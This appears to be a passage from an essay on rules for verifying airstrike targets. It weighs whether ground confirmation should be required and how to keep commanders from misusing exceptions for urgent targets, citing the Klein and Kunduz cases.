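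Armies would also object that the rule rewards an enemy who keeps observers away. An armed group could shoot suspected informants, put its rockets in ordinary houses and count on the missing ground check to protect them. The rule can reduce this advantage by treating some conduct as sufficient evidence. If a drone films rockets leaving a courtyard, the crew doesn't need a neighbour to confirm how the courtyard is being used, but it still has to find out who else is there. The group keeps its advantage when nobody has seen a rocket store in use. Making ground reports compulsory could also push armies into recruiting residents who would be in danger for answering. That is a good reason to accept substitutes fairly readily when they are independent.

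### Who decides that an exception applies

Commanders under pressure stretch exceptions. Colonel Klein declared "troops in contact" when no troops were near the tankers, and the controller at Kunduz in 2015 cited self-defence for a convoy that nobody was attacking. An exception for urgent targets would encourage the same misuse, particularly if the officer who wants to strike also declares the target urgent.

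A rule could require that officer to record which exception applies, what second source was available, and what the army would have lost by waiting. For planned strikes, someone outside the attacking unit could approve the exception in advance. In a real emergency nobody has time for that, but an investigator can compare the record with the video afterwards. An army that used the exception for urgent targets in most of its strikes would have good reason to suspect that the exception had replaced the rule.
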